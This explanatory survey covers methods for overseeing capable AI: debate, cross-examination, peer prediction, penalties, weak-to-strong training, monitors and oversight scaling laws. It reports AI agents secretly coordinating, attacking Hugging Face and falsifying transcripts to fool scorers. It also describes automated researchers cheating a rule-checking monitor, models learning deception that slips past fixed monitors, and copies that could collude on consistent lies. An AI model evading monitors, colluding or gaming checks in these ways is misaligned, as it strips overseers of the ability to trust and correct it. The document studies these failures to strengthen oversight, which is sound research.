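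Someone also has to know how likely each check is to expose a false claim. An organiser can list everything that would make a schedule wrong, but nobody can do that for an assessment of a new model's safety. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking. The answers the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliable a human checker would be.

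### Two copies argue before a judge

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask a model could have another copy of the model question it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two copies answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most useful true things, and developers train each copy to win. Each debater hears everything the other says, so the method relies on their opposing interests rather than on keeping them apart.

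Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose a debater says there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. There are four below 8, so the liar has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. The opponent picks that half and asks again. The liar might admit to one prime from 8 to 11 but must then claim two from 12 to 15. After two more rounds, the liar is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to know that 15 is 3 × 5.

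Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, whereas counting the primes directly would be infeasible. In theory, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. The number of queries the judge makes grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed number of queries.

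Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. In their one experiment, the judge was a small program that identified a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When debaters who supported rival answers chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which made the judge's job easier than it would be in an ordinary argument.

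Experiments in 2023 and 2024 used written arguments, with people or language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues summarise three of them, which compared debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant had the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. In the consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up. (How much debate helps also depends on how far the debaters outclass the judge.)

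### Cross-examining a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2020 and found, as *Debate update* reports, that dishonest debaters had many ways to evade challenges. For example, they could avoid precise answers, or make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. A debater might call a plan "cheap" and, when the opponent attacks the budget, say they meant cheap compared with the alternatives.

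Cross-examination is a remedy for ambiguity in debate that relies on being able to copy a model. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the overseer saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk being contradicted by its own copy.

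The saved copy plays the role of the second prover in the puzzle about the towns. With cross-examination, debate can in theory settle problems in NEXP as well as PSPACE. This result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano found that this assumption matters a great deal.

### A flaw that neither side can find

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime by picking a number X and arguing that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the debate moves to one of the ranges, the dishonest debater can split that range in the same way.

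Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random will miss it 999 times out of 1,000. An honest argument of the same length would pass every time, and the judge can't easily tell the two apart.

They didn't expect this example to cause much trouble, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a plausible sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the overall answer is wrong. The resulting argument usually contains a false step, but the debater who made it may not know where it is.

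One response is to make the model write out its whole argument in steps that people can judge, so that a checker can go through every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument may be too long for the model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short. Debate was attractive because the judge had to see only a small part of the full argument.

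Experts have the same difficulty with laypeople. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers would need either a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or some other reason to trust what a model has learned from data.

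### Betting on the parts of an argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments and changes the rules. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each sub-claim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and human judgement settles the final round.

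Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The argument fails because the estimator has said that the ten claims can't all be true. Obfuscation no longer works because the prover now has to know something that the estimator doesn't.

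Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do this without using vastly more computing power than the prover. But the bound on the computing power the estimator needs grows more than eightfold with each added sub-claim, so the prover has to break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

An honest prover can lose too, because an estimator can raise small doubts about every part of a good argument. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each sub-claim a probability of at most ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 would remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each of the 400 has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be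 right has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong.

The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three of the researchers corrected the definition in a version dated July 2026. Under the corrected definition, a dishonest prover can't gain on average, even from unstable arguments. But if every argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol will reject the claim. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every sub-claim that comes up, so it doesn't help with the doctor whose confidence comes from experience that can't be broken down into steps.

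### Scoring answers against one another

Other methods compare answers without having the copies argue. The simplest is a consistency test, in which the overseer asks several copies the same or related questions and looks for disagreement. If one copy says a program never writes to a file and another describes what the program writes there, at least one is wrong. As with reruns, matching answers may all be wrong.

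Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards an answer for helping someone predict the answers of others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A weak model, called the expert, estimates how probable another model's answer t is, first on its own and then after reading the answer s. The model that gave s receives

log P(t | s) − log P(t).

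The score is about 1.1 if reading s raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, and about −0.7 if it lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model that understands a tricky problem can help the expert predict other models' mistakes, because its answer shows where the problem is tricky.

If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately, provided the group is large and varied enough.

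In the experiments, peer prediction resisted deception better as the gap between the expert and the other models widened. Qiu and colleagues measured this gap by the ratio of the models' sizes. A model asked directly to judge answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size did worse than random guessing, but peer prediction still worked when the other models were more than 100 times the expert's size. In a training experiment, a model lost accuracy after it was trained on deceptive answers. Rewards from an expert with 135 million weights, about one-sixtieth the model's size, restored most of that accuracy.

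The proposed explanation is that an expert who can nearly solve a problem learns little from someone else's answer, while one who can't has to rely on it. For the weaker expert, an honest answer helps more and a misleading one does more harm, so the difference between the two answers' scores is larger and deception is easier to detect.

The trend wasn't fully consistent. When two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 360 million weights scored the honest copy higher 79% of the time, while an expert with 3 billion weights did so only 44% of the time. All the models are small or old by 2026 standards, and in most of the tests the deceptive ones were following an instruction to deceive. The pattern also held in a test with a model from the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that had learned to mislead people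 through training on human approval.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores with whether the answers were correct. For a consistency-based method, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, depending on the size of the scoring model. Peer prediction reached 0.19 with an expert model of 0.5 billion weights but fell to −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Direct judging by a model of 7 billion weights reached 0.24. Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result are always low, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing the methods. Peer prediction also did much better in mathematics and biology than in the humanities.

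Collusion is a more serious weakness for an overseer with copies of a single model, because if the model is scheming, all of its copies may be deceivers. The theorems cover one participant who lies while the others are honest. In one experiment with four participants, the deceivers scored better than the honest participants once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert could still pick out the deceivers at that point, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers.

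### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Developers can't take it for granted that copies are isolated, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult test of hacking skills and meant to keep each one separate. Some agents found a way to leave messages for the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.)

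Most of the agents that looked for a way to communicate had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. While trying to cheat, they came across traces of other agents in a service that supplied software to all of them. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. Some teamed up with agents that had exactly the same task. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a joint effort to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could trick it.

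Nobody was questioning these agents as witnesses, and they had tools that a copy answering questions in a sealed environment wouldn't need. But the incident undermines some other assumptions an overseer might make, such as that agents with separate scores will compete. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers", even though they realised that it was unethical and outside their task. That inclination could be a problem for debate, which needs copies that will expose each other's lies.

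Questioning separate copies also assumes that a new copy has no information about what earlier ones did. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board passed its accumulated work to a new agent with more computing budget as its own budget was running out. Even a restored model can read any notes that an earlier run left on a shared system.

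Overseers who compare agents' accounts also rely on the records being genuine. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to tamper with its transcript, its aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which was still investigating the incident.

### Copies that think alike

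Even perfectly isolated copies of a model may tell the same lie. They have the same weights, so they are likely to come up with the same excuse first, whereas two human suspects who haven't prepared a story will probably invent different ones. Each copy can also predict the other's answer by considering what it would say itself.

If a model picks cover story i with probability pᵢ, two copies will pick the same one with probability Σpᵢ². With ten equally likely stories, that is 10%. If the model picks its favourite 80% of the time and ten others 2% of the time each, the probability is about 64%. With a 64% chance of a match on each of five unrelated questions, two lying copies would still agree on all five about 11% of the time. If the copies have identical inputs and the software always picks the most probable text, they will agree every time.

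The overseer can reduce this risk by asking about details for which no false answer is the obvious choice, or by giving the copies different information beforehand. Davidson and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same factual mistakes, so using another company's model as a second witness helps less than it might seem.

Even if the provers in the puzzle about the towns think alike and share a complete plan, they may still get caught, because no way of painting three towns satisfies the rules. A false account of a motive, however, can be perfectly consistent. Suppose ten copies of a model have each reviewed its successor, and all of them want the successor released whether or not it is safe. Each copy can say that it found no problems, and comparing their answers won't reveal the lie. If the overseer instead asks for the results of a particular test, all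 ten may invent the same number, but the overseer can check it by running the test.

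## Controlling how a model is trained

A developer decides what data a model learns from, what earns a reward, and which saved version to release. To train a model to keep accounts, for example, a developer might supply 10,000 old ledgers, reward the model for each one it balances, save the weights every day, and release whichever version does best on ledgers it hadn't seen. A developer might also be able to use this control to train a model that has no tendency to lie. This would help because an overseer who compares the answers of a model's copies may never expose a lie if every copy gives the same false answer.

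Gradient descent turns these choices into changes in the weights. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how much the average reward J would change if that weight were slightly larger, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that raises J. It does this for all the weights at once, so nobody has to know what any of them does.

An imaginary model with a single weight θ shows what this can and can't control. The model does either A or B, and does A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). If A earns the reward a and B earns b, then J = pa + (1 − p)b, and the effect of a small change in θ is

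dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − b).

If A earns 1, B earns 0 and the model does each half the time, this slope is 0.25, and training makes A more common. If the model does A only once in 1,000 runs, the slope is about 0.001, so training changes little at first. If A and B earn the same reward, the slope is zero and training favours neither. Much of the disagreement about training is over behaviour that is rare during training and motives that earn the same reward.

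### What full access adds

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Pope and Belrose argued that developers can influence a model far more precisely than anyone can influence a person. Parents can only set examples, reward and punish, and a child may do the opposite of what they want. According to passages quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they still think these crude methods work strikingly well, since most people turn out reasonably pro-social. If parents could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate the exact changes that would produce the behaviour they wanted, as developers can with a network. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

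Some readers took the description of neural networks as "white boxes" to mean that people understand how the networks work. Pope replied that the term had almost nothing to do with understanding. He meant that optimisation works better with full access to a system, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea what happens inside it.

In a network with a billion weights, someone who could only change a weight and watch the result would need about a billion runs to find out which way to move each one. An overseer with full access can use backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the result in a single backward pass, using a few times the computation of an ordinary run.

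Byrnes agrees that developers have this access, but objects to the comparison with children. He thinks people are pro-social mainly because of evolved drives, and that nobody knows how to write those drives down. If he is right, the success of ordinary upbringing is weak evidence that rewards can instil good values. His objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that gradient descent changes a model's behaviour more precisely than rewards change a child's.

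### Different motives, same reward

A model that wants accurate accounts and one that wants the company to trust it with money can behave identically in training and earn the same reward, like the saint and the schemer in Cotra's story. Mikhail Samin argues in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that a capable model could have almost any goal and still do well in training, as long as it understood that it needed a high score. Gradient descent would then make it better at getting a high score without changing its goal.

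Pope and Belrose argued that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the network could use the same circuitry for something that improved its performance. This argument works if the plan is idle, since an idle plan takes up capacity and so lowers the reward slightly. In Samin's case, the hidden goal is the reason the model tries to score well, so removing it might lower the score.

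Pope gave another reason to expect simpler motives in the 2023 debate series. He thinks training favours short computations because a network can fit them in more positions. In a 100-layer network, a computation that needs all 100 layers fits in only one position, but one that needs 50 consecutive layers can start at any of 51 layers. A model that must first work out that pleasing its trainers serves some unrelated goal needs extra steps, so training should be less likely to produce it. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length in writing, because they can take the extra steps in text without using more layers.

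Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process removing it. He guesses that brains mostly edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, which would make current models easier to control than people. But he expects the most powerful future systems to learn more like brains do, and thinks the essay wouldn't apply to them. Belrose replied that the argument covers any system that developers update directly with full access.

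A model that understands its situation could also behave well during training in order to protect the goals it already has.

A developer who chose all the data and rewards may still not know what behaviour they produced in the model. After its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive released models, and suspects that changes to its training environments caused this. Its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

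Byrnes's main reason for pessimism applies even if careful training works, because some people won't use it. Someone who badly wants to make money or win a war may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may think it unethical to build only subservient systems, or may trust a safeguard that doesn't work. He expects well-supervised systems to exist alongside uncontrolled ones, and thinks the outcome will depend partly on whether defence is easier than attack. His objection is to the 1% estimate, and he doesn't dispute here that developers have unusually good tools.

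### How large a penalty has to be

A developer who sets the reward can also set penalties, which could make up for a low chance of catching misconduct. Suppose misconduct gains 1, the overseer catches it 1% of the time, and a model that is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty P. Its average reward is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P,

which is negative only if P is more than 99. If misconduct gains g and the overseer catches it with probability q, the penalty must exceed g(1 − q)/q. That is 9 for a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of detection. This is the rule that Saunders took from Bentham in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

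The rule assumes the model acts as if it knew the odds of being caught. But if it learns by trial and error, there is a 37% chance that the overseer catches none of its first 100 offences. In that case, each offence would have earned a reward of 1, and training would have made misconduct more common. Developers also often cap or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which would shrink a penalty of 99.

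The overseer must not overestimate the chance of detection either. An overseer who thinks it is 2% might set the penalty at 50, just above the 49 required. If the real chance is 1%, misconduct still earns 0.49 on average. The model may also be able to lower the chance of detection by choosing a subtler offence. Against a penalty of 100, an offence that the overseer catches only 0.1% of the time earns about 0.9 on average. Saunders recognised that a model unsure whether an action is forbidden would prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to detect.

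False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose honest work earns 0.2 on average, the penalty is 100, and the overseer wrongly punishes one honest attempt in 200. Honest work then earns

0.995 × 0.2 − 0.005 × 100 = −0.301,

so the model does better by refusing the task. In this example, no penalty can make honest work pay and misconduct lose unless fewer than about one honest attempt in 500 triggers a false alarm.

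Saunders describes a model that must write original essays, with an overseer who checks each one against a few random books from a large library. A large penalty for copying can deter the model from plagiarizing, but it may also make the model avoid topics where it could accidentally repeat a book it hasn't read. The model would then write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because fewer books could contain an accidental match.

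### Learning from a weaker teacher

Penalties and rewards both require judgements about the model's work, and an overseer less capable than the model will get some of these wrong. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a more capable model on the judgements of a less capable one and hope that it outperforms the weaker one. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this as a stand-in for people training a superhuman system. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2.

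The student usually did better than its teacher. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. It improved much less when it had to predict which chatbot responses people would prefer, a task closer to what developers train on.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

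The best score is what the stronger model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best score is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap.

A student can surpass its teacher if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the teacher mislabels a fifth of the examples at random. The student can't predict which ones, so it does best by giving the answer most labels support, which is the right one. But if the teacher always misreads double negatives, the student can learn that mistake too. This is how training could favour the human simulator in the story of the diamond. People's mistakes about work they don't understand probably have patterns, such as trusting confident writing.

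By 2026, models were doing this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched weak-to-strong training. According to Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026), human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the copies recovered 97% in five. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

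Calculating those percentages requires correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman model wouldn't have. An automated researcher could also steal the correct answers. Anthropic later reported that Claude can cheat by copying test labels from a remote service and by picking out its best results.

### Models that retrain other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examines whether models can find training methods that correct another model's faults. It covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), had reduced flattery, political bias and some ways of evading safety training.

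For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use data from the tests. They could read one another's results. Removing that ability seemed to slow their progress, but only one run tested this.

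The score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the method closed. A method that raised a model's result from 40% to 85%, for instance, would score (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.75. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that produced no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

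Anthropic reports that the agents covered between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool that audits a model by staging difficult conversations. Methods that the agents had optimised against only one test didn't transfer like this, so developers seem to need several measures of each failure.

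The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was inflated partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of a weaker overseer, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

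This is promising, but the gap between the two models was small, 156 against 158 on an index of general capability, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the model's results on the Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, whereas in the main experiments Petri was only a final test and played no part in choosing a method.

All of this research relied on failures that someone already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that rare or new failures have no benchmark for an automated researcher to improve on. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

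### When the detector becomes the reward

A developer with a good detector of misconduct, such as a probe or a model that reads transcripts, can use it to check a model after training. If the developer also lowers the reward during training whenever the detector flags misconduct, training reinforces both good behaviour and misconduct that the detector misses, as it does with a grader that reads the chain of thought.

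Suppose a model is honest in 500 of 1,000 runs and deceptive in the other 500, and a detector catches the deception in 499 of those and misses it in one. Suppose also that each round of training halves detected deception relative to honest behaviour and doubles undetected deception, because undetected deception gets more reward.

| Rounds of training | Runs with deception | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
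| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.03% |

Deception falls and then rises, but the alarms keep falling. After ten rounds, a developer who looked only at the alarms would think training had worked almost perfectly.

A detector stops being independent evidence once training has taught scheming models to pass it. If 10% of a developer's finished models are scheming, and the detector misses a fifth of these and never flags an honest one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of scheming. If training has taught every schemer to pass, the chance is 10%, the same as without the test.

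Using the detector only to reject finished models does less damage than training against it. Each rejected model is still evidence about the training method, and the models that pass haven't been adjusted thousands of times towards fooling the detector. However, a developer who keeps changing the method until a model passes is also searching for a model the detector misses, only more slowly.

Developers can keep some of their evidence independent by leaving it out of training. This is why OpenAI tries to hide models' written reasoning from graders. Chen and colleagues kept one test from their agents but used its results to choose which method to study further, so they relied on Petri for the final test in their main experiments.

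### A monitor that keeps learning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found the same fall and rise in an experiment with agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to deceive because deception earned more reward. In one task, an agent played a professional with a hidden aim or an unreported mistake, and a user asked about it. In others, the agents could answer questions or shop more successfully by using forbidden tools.

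When the researchers trained the agents against a fixed monitor, deception in the role-play fell at first and then rose sharply. Forbidden tool use followed the same pattern in the question-answering task. Agents found wording that the monitor missed, and training quickly made it common. One agent recommended expensive brands to earn a secret commission and invented a story about their quality. Another admitted to a mistake but presented a deliberate act as an accident.

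Li and colleagues then trained the monitor along with the agent. The monitor had to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it, and explain how the evidence supported the accusation. A separate verifier, which didn't change during training, checked that the quotations were real and that the explanation followed from them. If the accusation passed these checks, the monitor received a reward and the agent received a penalty. The monitor learned faster than the agent, so it could adapt to new tricks before they spread.

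The largest agent, with 8 billion weights, deceived in 80.1% of role-play cases after training with the fixed monitor. With a weaker monitor of 3 billion weights that kept learning, the rate was 5.6%. It was 7.2% with an updated monitor the same size as the agent, but the results varied too much for this difference to mean much. The weaker monitor caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 480 samples. It had no part in the training, so the agents hadn't learned to fool it.

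The fixed monitor also worked differently from the updated one, so updating may not explain the whole difference between them. A cleaner comparison used the same design with and without updating the monitor. Updating reduced the three agents' deception rates by very different amounts, from 96.6% to 7.2%, from 60.4% to 6.3% and from 22.4% to 9.4%. In the shopping task, the fixed monitors had already nearly stopped the largest agent from using forbidden tools.

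The weaker monitor had help from a verifier that was itself an 8-billion-parameter model, as large as the largest agent. The verifier's accuracy matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed the check that quotations were real, the verifier approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

They also proved that a fixed, imperfect verifier is good enough under certain conditions. A correct accusation earns the monitor c, a correct report that nothing is wrong earns 0, and any false report earns −c, so the right report always scores at least c more than a wrong one. If the verifier's average error on any case is at most ε, errors can reduce that lead by up to 2ε, so the right report still wins if ε is less than c/2. The penalty for deception must also outweigh whatever the agent gains by it.

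Li and colleagues estimated the verifier's error at 0.18c for their best version, based on error rates across a sample. The theorem requires the error to stay below c/2 in every possible case, including any that an agent might find during training. The theorem also describes where an ideal game settles, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that training real language models will reliably reach that point. The experiment is good evidence that overseers should keep updating their monitors, but agents much more capable than the verifier might still learn to fool both the monitor and the verifier.

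### When models do the training

At AI companies, models increasingly do this training and monitoring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models must use the code and data from published research to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic classes work led by Claude as AL4, and humans still supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers research and development in general, so it doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions about data, rewards or releases.

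Those decisions can stay with people even if models do most of the work. In the August study, the agents chose the training methods and data, but people chose the failures, tests, rules and time limits, and so still decided what counted as an improvement. A copy of Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, did part of the supervision by reading the agents' code before each run and deciding whether it followed the rules.

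The agents sometimes tried to get around those rules. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, agents used training data that imitated the format of the tests, or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor caught no cheating in the methods finally reported for each failure.

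The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 was also the model that confirmed the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it has caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people and agents could also both miss honest errors.

Pope and Belrose thought that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Samin replied that a weak system's success in overseeing another weak system is little evidence that it could oversee a much stronger one. Whether the process can continue also depends on what "controllable" means. If each generation is trustworthy and makes sure its successor is too, the process could continue for a long time. But if people can only prevent each generation from doing serious harm while it works,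 its help in training the next might be dishonest.

Even a reliable process can fail if it has to work many times in a row. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that the first ten handovers all succeed is about 60%. People could improve those odds by stopping after a bad handover, but to detect one they would need a test that the models hadn't designed or trained against.

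## How oversight changes as the capability gap widens

When one generation of AI oversees the next, its chance of success presumably depends on how much more capable the new model is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) investigated this relationship in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of varying strength play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, then used the results to estimate how well a weaker model could oversee a stronger one.

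### Ratings for overseers

The method comes from chess, where Elo ratings turn a record of wins and losses into a prediction for the next match. In each game, Engels and colleagues give every model two ratings, one for playing the overseer (the "Guard") and one for playing the overseen side (the "Houdini"). An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

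If the two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseen side leads by 400 points, the overseer wins one match in 11, or 9%. If the lead is 800 points, the overseer wins 1% of matches.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They propose that skill at a game rises with general capability between two plateaus. Below some level g₁, a model can't play at all and a little more capability doesn't help, as with a toddler at chess. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as adults do at noughts and crosses. In between, they assume a straight line:

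E(g) = E₁ + m(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and the slope m is the number of points of skill that a model gains for each point of general capability.

One test of this used a counting game. Two players take turns counting to 21, each saying from one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by ending each turn on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. When language models wrote programs to play the game, the results showed both plateaus with a rise between them. The programs stopped improving once the models had found the winning method. The results fit this pattern less closely for the weaker models.

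### What the overseer's position is worth

The model proposed by Engels and colleagues suggests a way to measure an overseer's structural advantage, though they don't use that term. If an overseer wins 91% of the time against an equally capable model, its position gives it a 400-point Elo advantage, because nothing else separates the two. This is an interpretation of their model; they say only that a good oversight game should favour the overseer from the start and reward the overseer's capability more than its opponent's.

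On the sloped parts of the two curves, the overseer's lead in the game is

h + (m_G − m_H)g − m_H Δ.

Let g be the overseer's general capability, measured from a chosen starting level, and h its head start over an equally capable opponent at that level. The slopes for the two sides are m_G and m_H, and Δ is the capability gap. Suppose the head start is 400 points and both slopes are 1. A gap of 400 points cancels the head start, giving the overseer even odds, and a gap of 800 puts it 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of winning.

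A fixed head start therefore makes up for a fixed gap, whose size depends on m_H. If both slopes were 0.25, the same 400 points would make up for a gap of 1,600. If m_H were zero, as in checking a factorisation, the head start would make up for any gap, because extra capability wouldn't improve the overseen model's chance of escaping.

The slope m_G matters only if the overseer also becomes more capable. People improve far more slowly than models do, so for an unaided human overseer the first and last terms determine the result. Developers can raise g by giving the job to a model they trust, but then the difference between the slopes starts to matter. Suppose the overseer has a head start of 200 points and a slope of 0.5, while the system it oversees has a slope of 1. Once both have gained 400 points of general capability, the head start is gone, even though their general capability is still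 equal.

### Who gains from more capability

Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate these slopes. In one of them, Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly their enemy. The enemy eliminates a villager each night, and each day the remaining players discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. More capable models did better in both roles, but capability helped the villagers, who represent the overseer, more than it helped the enemy.

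The second game was debate, with the judge as the overseer. Two models defended opposite answers to a question over three rounds. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't, probably because a stronger debater on the wrong side also faced a stronger opponent. This pattern held on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

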